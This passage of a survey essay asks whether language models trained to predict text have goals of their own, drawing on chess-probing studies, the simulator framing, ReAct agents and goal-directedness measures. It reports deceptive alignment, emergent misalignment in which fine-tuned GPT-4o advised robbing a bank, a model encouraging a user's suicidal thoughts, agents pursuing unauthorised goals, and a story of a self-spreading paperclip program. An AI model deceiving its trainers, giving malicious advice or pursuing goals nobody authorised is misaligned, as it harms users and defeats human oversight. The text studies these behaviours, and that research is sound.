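Hubinger and colleagues describe one way around the difficulty, which they call deceptive alignment. An optimiser that understood how its training worked might predict well in order to serve some other goal, and training would then preserve the optimiser. But it must already have that goal, so deceptive alignment can't explain how a predictor would get its first one.

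The argument from human motives is also weaker than it seems. A network that predicts a million authors has to represent many motives and switch between them when the text changes, because holding on to one author's motives would make it predict the next author badly. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect a network to take goals from its context and drop them when the text ends, but much less reason to expect it to have a lasting goal of its own.

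## A model trained on chess transcripts and the players it imitates

If a network's goals come from its context and disappear when the text ends, the agent may be something other than the network. Several writers think the predictor has no goals but can generate characters who do.

### A law that moves animals and rocks

*Simulators*, janus's 2022 essay from Conjecture, compares a language model to a law of physics. The same law governs an animal looking for food and a rock rolling downhill, and it would be a mistake to attribute the animal's goal to the law. Similarly, one student may fail an exam that another passes, though both obey the same laws of physics, so a failure is evidence about the student rather than the laws. janus calls the model a simulator and the people and things in its text simulacra.

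A model will write both sides of a quarrel, and will make a villain's plan fail if that fits the story. When the scene changes and the villain disappears, the model does nothing to keep him in the story. janus calls the general claim the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability.

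janus disagrees with people who describe GPT as an agent that wants only to play its roles well. Such an agent, janus argues, should try to make its text easier to predict and to stop anyone from switching it off. Pretraining on existing text doesn't reward a model for doing either.

One critic objected that agency would help with prediction. Suppose a text gives the scrambled form of a secret password and then the password. The best way to predict the password might be to pay the writer to reveal it. But a network in pretraining cannot act before it gives its probabilities, so training cannot reward it for getting the password that way.

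The comparison with physics has a weakness that janus partly acknowledges. The laws of physics contain no French, so a student's knowledge of French is entirely in the student, whereas a model's is mostly in its weights, which correspond to the laws in this comparison. The essay also describes GPT as a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that training has given it no objective other than prediction. The essay therefore can't be used to rule out a mesa-optimiser.

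### The author behind the text

A predictor can predict text better if it infers who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, without author labels, to predict the next statement.

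After five statements, a simple formula applied to the network's internal state identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average for the first type of author, 89% of what it wrote fitted that type. He concludes that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next, but that it can act like a particular author.

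These authors have beliefs but no goals. For evidence about goals, Andreas cites an earlier experiment in which a language model answered questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were true. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the questions. Andreas thinks they changed the goal of the author the model was imitating. They may also have changed how much that author knew, since professors are usually better informed than conspiracy theorists.

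Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot playing a role to an improviser, because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. Suppose you ask it to think of an object, which you then try to guess with yes-or-no questions. When you give up, it names something that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that reply, it may name something else that also fits, so it had not chosen an object at the start. (A reasoning model could choose one by writing it down where you can't see it.) They think the character is similarly open, and that each line of the conversation narrows the range of characters the chatbot could be playing.

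In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions". A user who tricks a polite chatbot into making threats has brought out a different character, not the model's true self. They limit this account to base models and say that later training may start to break down the distinction between simulator and character.

### Reading a player's strength from the moves

Chess is a cleaner test than conversation, because we know what the players want and can measure how well they pursue it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on the written records of 16 million games from the website Lichess. A record might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned only to predict the next character. Karvonen didn't give them the rules or the players' ratings, but the larger network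 still made legal moves 99.8% of the time. By the tenth turn, every game in a sample of 100 had departed from all those in the training data, so the network wasn't just copying games it had seen.

To test whether the network tracked the board, Karvonen trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal state. The best probes identified about 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. He then changed the internal state to remove a piece that the network was about to move. Afterwards, 92% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 40.5% before. The network therefore uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

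The model also estimates how good the players are. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the random network. This estimate is useful for predicting moves because strong and weak players often play differently in the same position.

Karvonen next altered the estimate, with the same method that Maar and colleagues later used to steer rhymes. His "skill vector" is the difference between the network's average states in 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones. Adding it should make the network play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should do the opposite. He had the network play the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program, 5,000 times in each condition. Some games started normally and others after twenty random moves. The larger network's win rates were:

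| Start of the game | Unaltered | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After twenty random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In normal games the network had little room to improve, perhaps because the average player in its training data was already better than it was. In games with random openings it won only 16.7% of the time, but it won more than twice as often with the skill vector, so it could have played these strange positions much better than it did. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as the work of weak players. The network probably predicts more bad play after random moves because they look like bad play.

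This is good evidence that the predictor doesn't want to win. A player who wanted to win would play as well as she could, even if she took over after twenty random moves. The comparison with physics also fails here, because a law of physics has no skill that it could leave unused.

The skill vector represents a player's ability rather than a desire to win, since weak players want to win too. Nearly everyone in the records was presumably trying to win, so the network could learn how such people play without representing their aim separately. If researchers added many games in which strong players were trying to lose, a network trained on all the games would need to distinguish a player's aim from their ability in order to predict moves well. The researchers could then look for the network's representation of the aim and try to change it.

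### Outplaying the players in the data

A model trained to imitate chess players can play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer on games by players rated no higher than 1000 and another on games by players rated no higher than 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a very low sampling temperature.

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the more probable tokens. If the model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ the program picks it with probability

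$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, these are the model's own probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, the program almost always picks the most probable option.

In a simplified example, three players often reach the same position, and each move is a single token. Each player finds the one good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake, always the same one, which the other two never make. A model that has learned equally from all three gives the good move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the good move as often as they do. At 0.5 it plays the good move 57% of the time, and at 0.1 it does so 99.7% of the time. A low temperature works like a majority vote, because the players agree on the good move and split their votes among the bad ones.

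The vote works only if the players make different mistakes. If they all made the same one, the model would give it a probability of 60%, and at a temperature of 0.1 it would play the good move less than 2% of the time. This may be why a third model, trained on players rated no higher than 1500, did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of that dataset. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors.

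They also prove that, in an idealised version of this setting with a temperature of 1, the model can't beat its best teacher, because its results are an average of its teachers' results. Lowering the temperature improved the 1000 model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, as we would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions no human expert could have devised.

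### Who wants to win?

The extra wins at low temperature come from changing a number in the program that picks the tokens. The network's weights and its probabilities for any given position are the same at every temperature, so the wins don't come from a stronger desire in the network, and the program that picks the tokens has no desires. A system can therefore get better at winning without any part of it caring more about winning.

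The imitated player is a more plausible candidate, although this player need not exist as a real person, since the training data of the 1000 model contained nobody who played at 1500. It is also unclear whether the player meets the working definition of an agent. Zhang and colleagues found some relevant evidence when they mapped the model's internal states, where positions that one side had already won were separate from undecided ones. But neither they nor Karvonen tested whether the network picks moves because of where they lead, as other researchers did with the chess network Leela.

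An opponent might not care whether the model is an agent or is only playing one. If you leave your queen undefended, you should expect to lose it, and you can predict this by treating the character as a player who wants to win. One could argue that a character which reliably selects winning moves is goal-directed in every way that matters. Shanahan and colleagues come close to this view when they consider chatbots that can send emails or use a bank account. They say the distinction between playing an agent and being one then starts to look "a little moot". Someone who sends money to a fraudulent account because of a chatbot playing a fraudster has still lost the money.

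The counter-reply is that a different prompt produces a player who loses. In Karvonen's experiment, the model, with the same weights, played far below its ability after twenty random moves. If the aim of winning belonged to the weights, it should have persisted after those moves.

This is a good reason to deny that the weights have the aim, but a poor one to deny that a run has it while the run lasts. People's aims also depend on their circumstances. A father who usually plays to win may lose to his daughter on purpose, and he is an agent in both games. Unlike the chess network, he has a reason for switching, perhaps that he wants her to enjoy chess, and he has that reason whether he wins or loses. The network plays well after one opening and badly after another because each continuation is likely, and it has no further purpose that we know of.

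The counter-reply matters more in practice if a prompt can easily change the character. If nearly every prompt produced the same player, it would be less important that the weights could also produce others.

### One character in most conversations

Post-training is meant to produce this kind of stability. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe it as teaching a model that can play many characters to play one, a helpful AI assistant. To see how this character relates to the others, they asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average internal state for each role. The states differed most along a single dimension, with fantastical characters at one end and roles like "reviewer" at the other. The models' default assistant was very close to the end with roles like "reviewer".

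This dimension seems to come from pretraining. The base version of Gemma 2, one of the models, arranged the roles in almost the same way. The researchers had it read text written by the post-trained version, so this result shows that a base model distinguishes the characters, but not that it would produce them in the same way. When they steered base models towards the assistant's end, helpful human characters such as coaches became more likely.

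Researchers can measure and change individual traits with persona vectors, which they compute in much the same way as Karvonen's skill vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can subtract such a vector to suppress a trait, or use it to monitor whether the trait is getting stronger.

Lu and colleagues used a measure they had developed to track how well models stayed in the assistant character during long conversations. The models stayed in character when users asked coding and practical questions, but drifted when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 drifted so far that it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. It behaved better when the researchers kept its internal state within the normal range for an assistant. They conclude that post-training "only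 loosely tethers" a model to its character. Newer commercial models may be more stable than the three they tested.

Further training can replace the character altogether. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code that the data presented as educational. This second result fits Andreas's account well, because a teacher and a saboteur might write the same insecure code, but only the saboteur would be likely to give malicious advice about other things.

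Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The effect also appeared in a version that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training can't be the whole explanation. It appeared again when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and conveys very little about how a villain behaves, the researchers suspect that the model already had a representation of such a character and that the reward only strengthened it. Some of these models described themselves in their hidden reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

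Wang and colleagues looked for this representation among the model's internal features, which they identified with a tool trained on GPT-4o's processing of pretraining text. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the malicious behaviour.

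Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features back to models' training text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for those most closely connected to the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They also made as many as 62% of responses misaligned by strengthening single features in four open models.

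These results support the idea that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that later training makes one of them the default. They also weaken the claim that a character's aims belong only to the prompt. In Karvonen's network, the moves so far determined what sort of player would continue. But a request for ways to make money quickly doesn't imply a criminal character, so the fine-tuned GPT-4o's advice to rob a bank has to come partly from its weights, which now favour a malicious character in conversations on many subjects. An assistant's refusal to help with a nerve agent also has to come partly from the weights. It is therefore reasonable to attribute such dispositions to the model, even if an unusual conversation or further training on a few hundred examples can change them.

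It is less clear that these dispositions are goals. The researchers judged the models by their answers, and a model could recommend a robbery because a villain would say that, without representing what would happen if the user followed the advice.

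## A frozen model placed in a loop with tools and feedback

A chatbot that recommends a robbery usually receives no information about what happened when the user took its advice. Developers can change this with a program that carries out the model's commands and adds the results to its context. Like the creature shivering at 35 degrees, the model then has a way to change its surroundings and a closed loop in which it receives feedback about the change.

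### Looking for a knife

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind around PaLM-540B, a frozen base model from Google with 540 billion weights. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The player reads a description of a room, types commands such as "open fridge 1" and reads what happens. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps to finish.

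At step $t$ the model reads a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where the $o$ are observations and the $a$ are its earlier actions, and it gives each possible next action a probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of actions from the game's commands, $\mathcal{A}$, to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is everything that can be written in ordinary language. A command changes the household and returns an observation, while a sentence from $\mathcal{L}$, which they call a thought, changes only the context. As examples, they put in the prompt two records of a person solving other tasks of the same kind and writing down some thoughts along the way. The program always chose the most probable token.

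In one game the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The model first wrote that it needed to find a knife, clean it at the sink and put it on the countertop. It then listed likely places for a knife and wrote that it would check them one by one. It went to six cabinets and three drawers. Six of the nine were closed, and it did not open them. It found a knife on the second countertop, took it and wrote that it should now go to the sink. It cleaned the knife there and put it on the first countertop.

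The same model played the same game with prompts that contained no thoughts. It found the knife sooner, but tried to clean it while standing at a countertop, and the game returned "Nothing happens." It then kept moving between the same three countertops, repeating commands that had no effect.

The system with thoughts completed 71% of 134 new games with the best of six prompts, and 57% on average across all six. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%. BUTLER, a program trained to imitate 100,000 expert records for each kind of task, reached 37% in the best of eight runs.

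These results matter for the objective argument because PaLM could work through a many-step task in a household it had not seen, when a program gave it the means, even though nobody had rewarded it for finishing a task. The goal came from the prompt, which stated the task and showed two people completing similar ones, so a completed task was a likely continuation. If the prompt had ended after "Your task is to", the model would probably have made up a task and carried it out. This fits the idea that a predictor takes its goals from its context.

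### Whether the thoughts guide the actions

Completing a task shows agency under the working definition only if the system chose its actions for the outcomes it represented. The model's thoughts look like such representations, since before going to the sink it wrote that it would clean the knife there. But it might have written the thought and gone to the sink only because both came next in the examples.

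Yao and colleagues give some evidence that the thoughts affect the model's actions. In a failing run, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to a later one. The model then changed its actions and completed the task. This is a single example, though, and the hints gave the model new information.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati tested the thoughts more systematically on four later, post-trained models in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024). They replaced the thoughts in the examples with a stock phrase unrelated to the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate went from 28% to 30%, GPT-3.5 Instruct's from 45% to 41%, and GPT-4's from 23% to 37%. They conclude that the content of the thoughts has very little influence. That seems right for the three OpenAI models, but Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell from 57% to 30%,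 a large drop even for a test of only 60 games.

The choice of examples had a much bigger effect. When both examples showed a different kind of task from the one assigned, no model succeeded more than 7% of the time, although the tasks share most of their commands. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two. Verma and colleagues infer that the models were finding the nearest match in their context and copying it.

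Someone who understands what putting an object away achieves can do it twice, so these failures are good evidence that the models relied heavily on the pattern of the examples. The models may still have represented some outcomes, and a base model has a special reason to depend on examples, because they are its main evidence of what sort of text it is continuing. But given these failures, PaLM's success rate can't establish whether it chose actions for their results. Verma and colleagues could not test PaLM itself because it was not publicly available.

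### The model or the system around it

PaLM alone could not have moved a knife, so perhaps the agent was PaLM together with the program that ran its commands. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model this way, as a language model plus a harness. The definition does not specify how much each part contributes.

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a GPT model to a forklift. He is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram load, but with a forklift he would be stronger than her. If we measure strength by what someone can get done, it belongs to the man and the forklift together. Barak thinks intelligence can work in the same way, with the model solving whatever problem it is given and an agent using it to pursue the agent's own goals. That agent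 may be a person or an AI system made from the model by prompting or further training. Since many agents can use the same model, he expects a world with many competing agents to be more likely than one with a single dominant agent, though he adds that this might not be safer.

The forklift comparison works well for someone who asks a chatbot one question at a time. It works less well for the household game, where the person specified a clean knife on a countertop and the model, unlike a forklift, chose where to go and when. Barak also supports his view by noting that the vast majority of the computation spent on GPT models goes into prediction. But the share of computation is a poor guide to where a system's aims come from, since a little fine-tuning on insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o behave maliciously.

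*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also starts from a model with no wants, but reaches a more alarming conclusion. In its story, a user asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and its answer is to buy them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code. The user decides not to run the program.

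The essay then describes what could have happened if he had. The program might have crashed or placed many orders. Or, in one of its many calls, the model might have identified poor coordination and written code to improve it. Later calls could have added a shared database, spread the program to other machines and shut down rival branches. The resulting system would pursue paperclips relentlessly, although every call used the same weights and the model itself did not have the goal of making paperclips. The model wrote the program because it was good at answering questions, and a program that pursues a goal was a good answer.

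The later steps of this story need the generated code to work repeatedly without help. The first step needs much less, since a few lines of code that call a model, run what it writes and call it again are a simple harness. So even if a model has no goals of its own, it doesn't follow that a system containing it has none. The safeguard in the story was the user's refusal to run the code, and a harness that runs commands automatically removes it.

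*AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, also locates beliefs and desires in the larger system. It discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a planning procedure. Such a system stores sentences about its situation, aims and plans, and the model reads them when it chooses what to do. The paper argues that these sentences can play the part that beliefs and desires play in a person. In the household game, "Now I find a knife" would record a belief, and "Next, I need to take it" something like an intention.

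Their case depends on whether the stored sentences affect what the system does. If changing the sentence about where the knife is would send the system to a different room, the sentence functions much like a belief. If the system would act the same way regardless, calling the sentence a belief explains nothing. Verma and colleagues' results suggest that the answer varies between models, so the question has to be settled separately for each system.

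### An agent without a stable identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object that language model agents are not coherent enough to count as normal agents. They say an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, recognisable as the same agent from moment to moment and across sessions, and consistent in its descriptions and actions. They regard these conditions as necessary for agency but not sufficient.

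They blame the lack of memory between exchanges, the randomness of sampling, and the fact that small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's behaviour. They add that everything a model learns about the world reaches it as text, which may be ambiguous or incomplete.

Randomness and lack of memory are less serious problems for a system in a loop. Yao and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and the context gave their system a record of what it had done. Perrier and Bennett reply that this continuity depends on how somebody selects or summarises the text, and that the underlying model still has no memory. But H.M. would have relied on notes in much the same way, and we would still have called him an agent if someone else had kept them for him.

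Their point about wording is the strongest of the four. When Verma and colleagues replaced words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell from 28% to under 2%. If changing a few words can make a goal disappear, it is hardly a goal of the system. GPT-3.5 Instruct, however, was unaffected.

Recognising the same agent in a later session is important if we want to hold it to a promise. It is less clear why a system must exist after a session ends to act during that session. The emulated person would still have decided to leave the lecture even if nobody ever pressed the button again.

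### Measures of goal-directedness

Perrier and Bennett also claim that we can't reliably identify agentic behaviour from a model's internal activity, so we have to judge from the output. But output can mislead, because a system may fail to reach a goal for lack of ability, or succeed by copying an example.

In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that gets round this by comparing a system's results with what its abilities would allow. By this measure, a porter who can carry twenty boxes an hour but carries ten is less directed towards moving boxes than one who can carry only ten and does. Karvonen's chess network would score badly after twenty random moves. MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's test into a formula that measures how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is trying to maximise something.

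Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with a search for a language model's internal representation of its task. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, move to a goal square in a grid, one step at a time. The model received the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like. A standard search algorithm computed the best moves for comparison.

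The model chose one of the best moves 97% of the time on the smallest grids but 79% on the largest, and 100% of the time on open grids but 67% in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the route it had to take rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it was partly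 doing what players in its training text do, even when this didn't serve the goal in its prompt.

In the second half of the study, the researchers trained a small network to predict what was on a square from its coordinates and the model's internal state. It was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the goal and the model's own position close to their true locations, but it often missed walls. On grids where the small network was 76% accurate, a simpler linear formula was only 39% accurate. The researchers call the decoded picture a cognitive map.

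They then checked the model's mistakes against the map decoded from it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a wrong move would fit the decoded map by chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so even a random move would fit about half the time. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, 87% against 83% on average, so the decoded map is at best a rough copy of whatever the model was using.

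Another small network tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once from its internal state. It identified the first move 41.5% of the time using the state from before the model reasoned about the grid, and 66.5% using the state from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with the state from before the reasoning, but got the first five all correct only 7% of the time. Guessing each move separately would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but a network that had only learned to repeat the first move would also beat that, because routes often run straight for several squares.

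The main gap in the evidence is causal. Jenner and colleagues could change the chess network's move by altering its internal state for one square in one layer. When Arghal and colleagues changed single layers at the places where they had read the maps, the changes had little effect. They could shift the model's choice only by replacing its internal state in every layer at once, either where it read the grid or just before it answered. Replacing everything the model had computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid. So the study shows that the model contains information about the goal and the coming moves, but not that it uses this information to choose.

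The study also covers one model and one simple task. When the researchers hid the parts of the grid that the model had not visited, it walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a leading model in late 2025, also went back to known dead ends, though newer models may not. The researchers chose the goal in every grid, so the study tests whether a model pursues a goal that someone gives it, which is what the working definition requires. It doesn't address whether the model has goals of its own.

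### What reinforcement learning adds

Van Duijn and colleagues describe current agents that write and run code, browse the web and work with one another, in fields such as medicine, logistics and finance. The harness repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without waiting for a person. By late 2026 some of these systems could work for hours after a single request, and some had pursued goals that nobody had authorised.

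Such a goal is hard to explain by comparing the model to a forklift, because no driver chose it. These systems have frozen weights, so if they are agents, frozen weights do not prevent agency. But developers had post-trained the models inside them, normally with reinforcement learning, so the systems' behaviour is much weaker evidence about what prediction alone can produce.

In its basic form, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights $\theta$ in the direction

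$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $R$ is the reward for a whole run. If a run succeeds, every action in it becomes more probable, including those taken long before the reward.

Suppose that, in a collection of game records, 60% of players with a dirty knife walk to the sink, and the rest try to clean it where they stand and never finish. A model that predicts these records does best by giving the walk a probability of 60%, while a model rewarded only for a clean knife does best by always walking to the sink. Sampling from the predictor at a low temperature would also make it choose the walk nearly every time. But if only 40% of the players had walked to the sink, a low temperature would make the predictor try to clean the knife on the spot, as most players did, while reinforcement learning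 would still favour the walk.

Reinforcement learning therefore favours whatever helps a model choose actions by their results. It doesn't guarantee that the model will represent those results, since Krueger's single adjustable number also came to make actions with good consequences more likely.

The two kinds of training can overlap. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 runs in which a model using ReAct had answered a question correctly by searching Wikipedia, and trained smaller models to predict the text of those runs. With prompting alone, these smaller models had done worse with ReAct than with any of three simpler methods. After the extra training, ReAct was the best of the four, and a model with 8 billion weights beat every prompted model with 62 billion. The training still used the next-token loss, but when $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, only successful runs contribute to the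 formula above, so training a model on successful runs alone has a similar effect. A developer could truthfully say that such a model was trained only to predict text, even though someone selected the text of these runs because the answers were correct.

Few studies directly compare base and post-trained models in the household game, and their results conflict. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions completed 78% of the games with the prompt that worked best for PaLM, which completed 71%. Yao and colleagues think the instruction training may explain this, but the two models differed in many other ways. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. The post-trained version solved 40% of tasks with ReAct prompting and did better than the base version. It also beat several other post-trained models,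 so post-training can't be the only factor.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, completed fewer than 30% of the games in Verma and colleagues' tests with the original kind of prompt. Unlike PaLM, both had been trained as assistants. They probably did poorly because the prompt is a record to continue, which is what a base model does, while a chat model has learned to answer someone. Reinforcement learning also had mixed results in a simulated online shop. Adding it to a program that imitated human shoppers raised the average score from 59.9 to 62.4, but the share of purchases that met every requirement stayed at about 29%. PaLM, with one example in its prompt, reached 40%, and human experts reached 60%.

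None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. A better experiment would test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, in the same harness, and vary the examples and the thoughts as Verma and colleagues did. If the base version succeeded only when the examples matched the task, while the trained version also succeeded with mismatched examples, reinforcement learning would have supplied something that prediction had not. An older base model would be preferable, because one trained in 2026 was probably trained on many records of AI agents at work, including agents shaped by reinforcement learning. Its predictions would therefore not show what a model learns from human writing alone.
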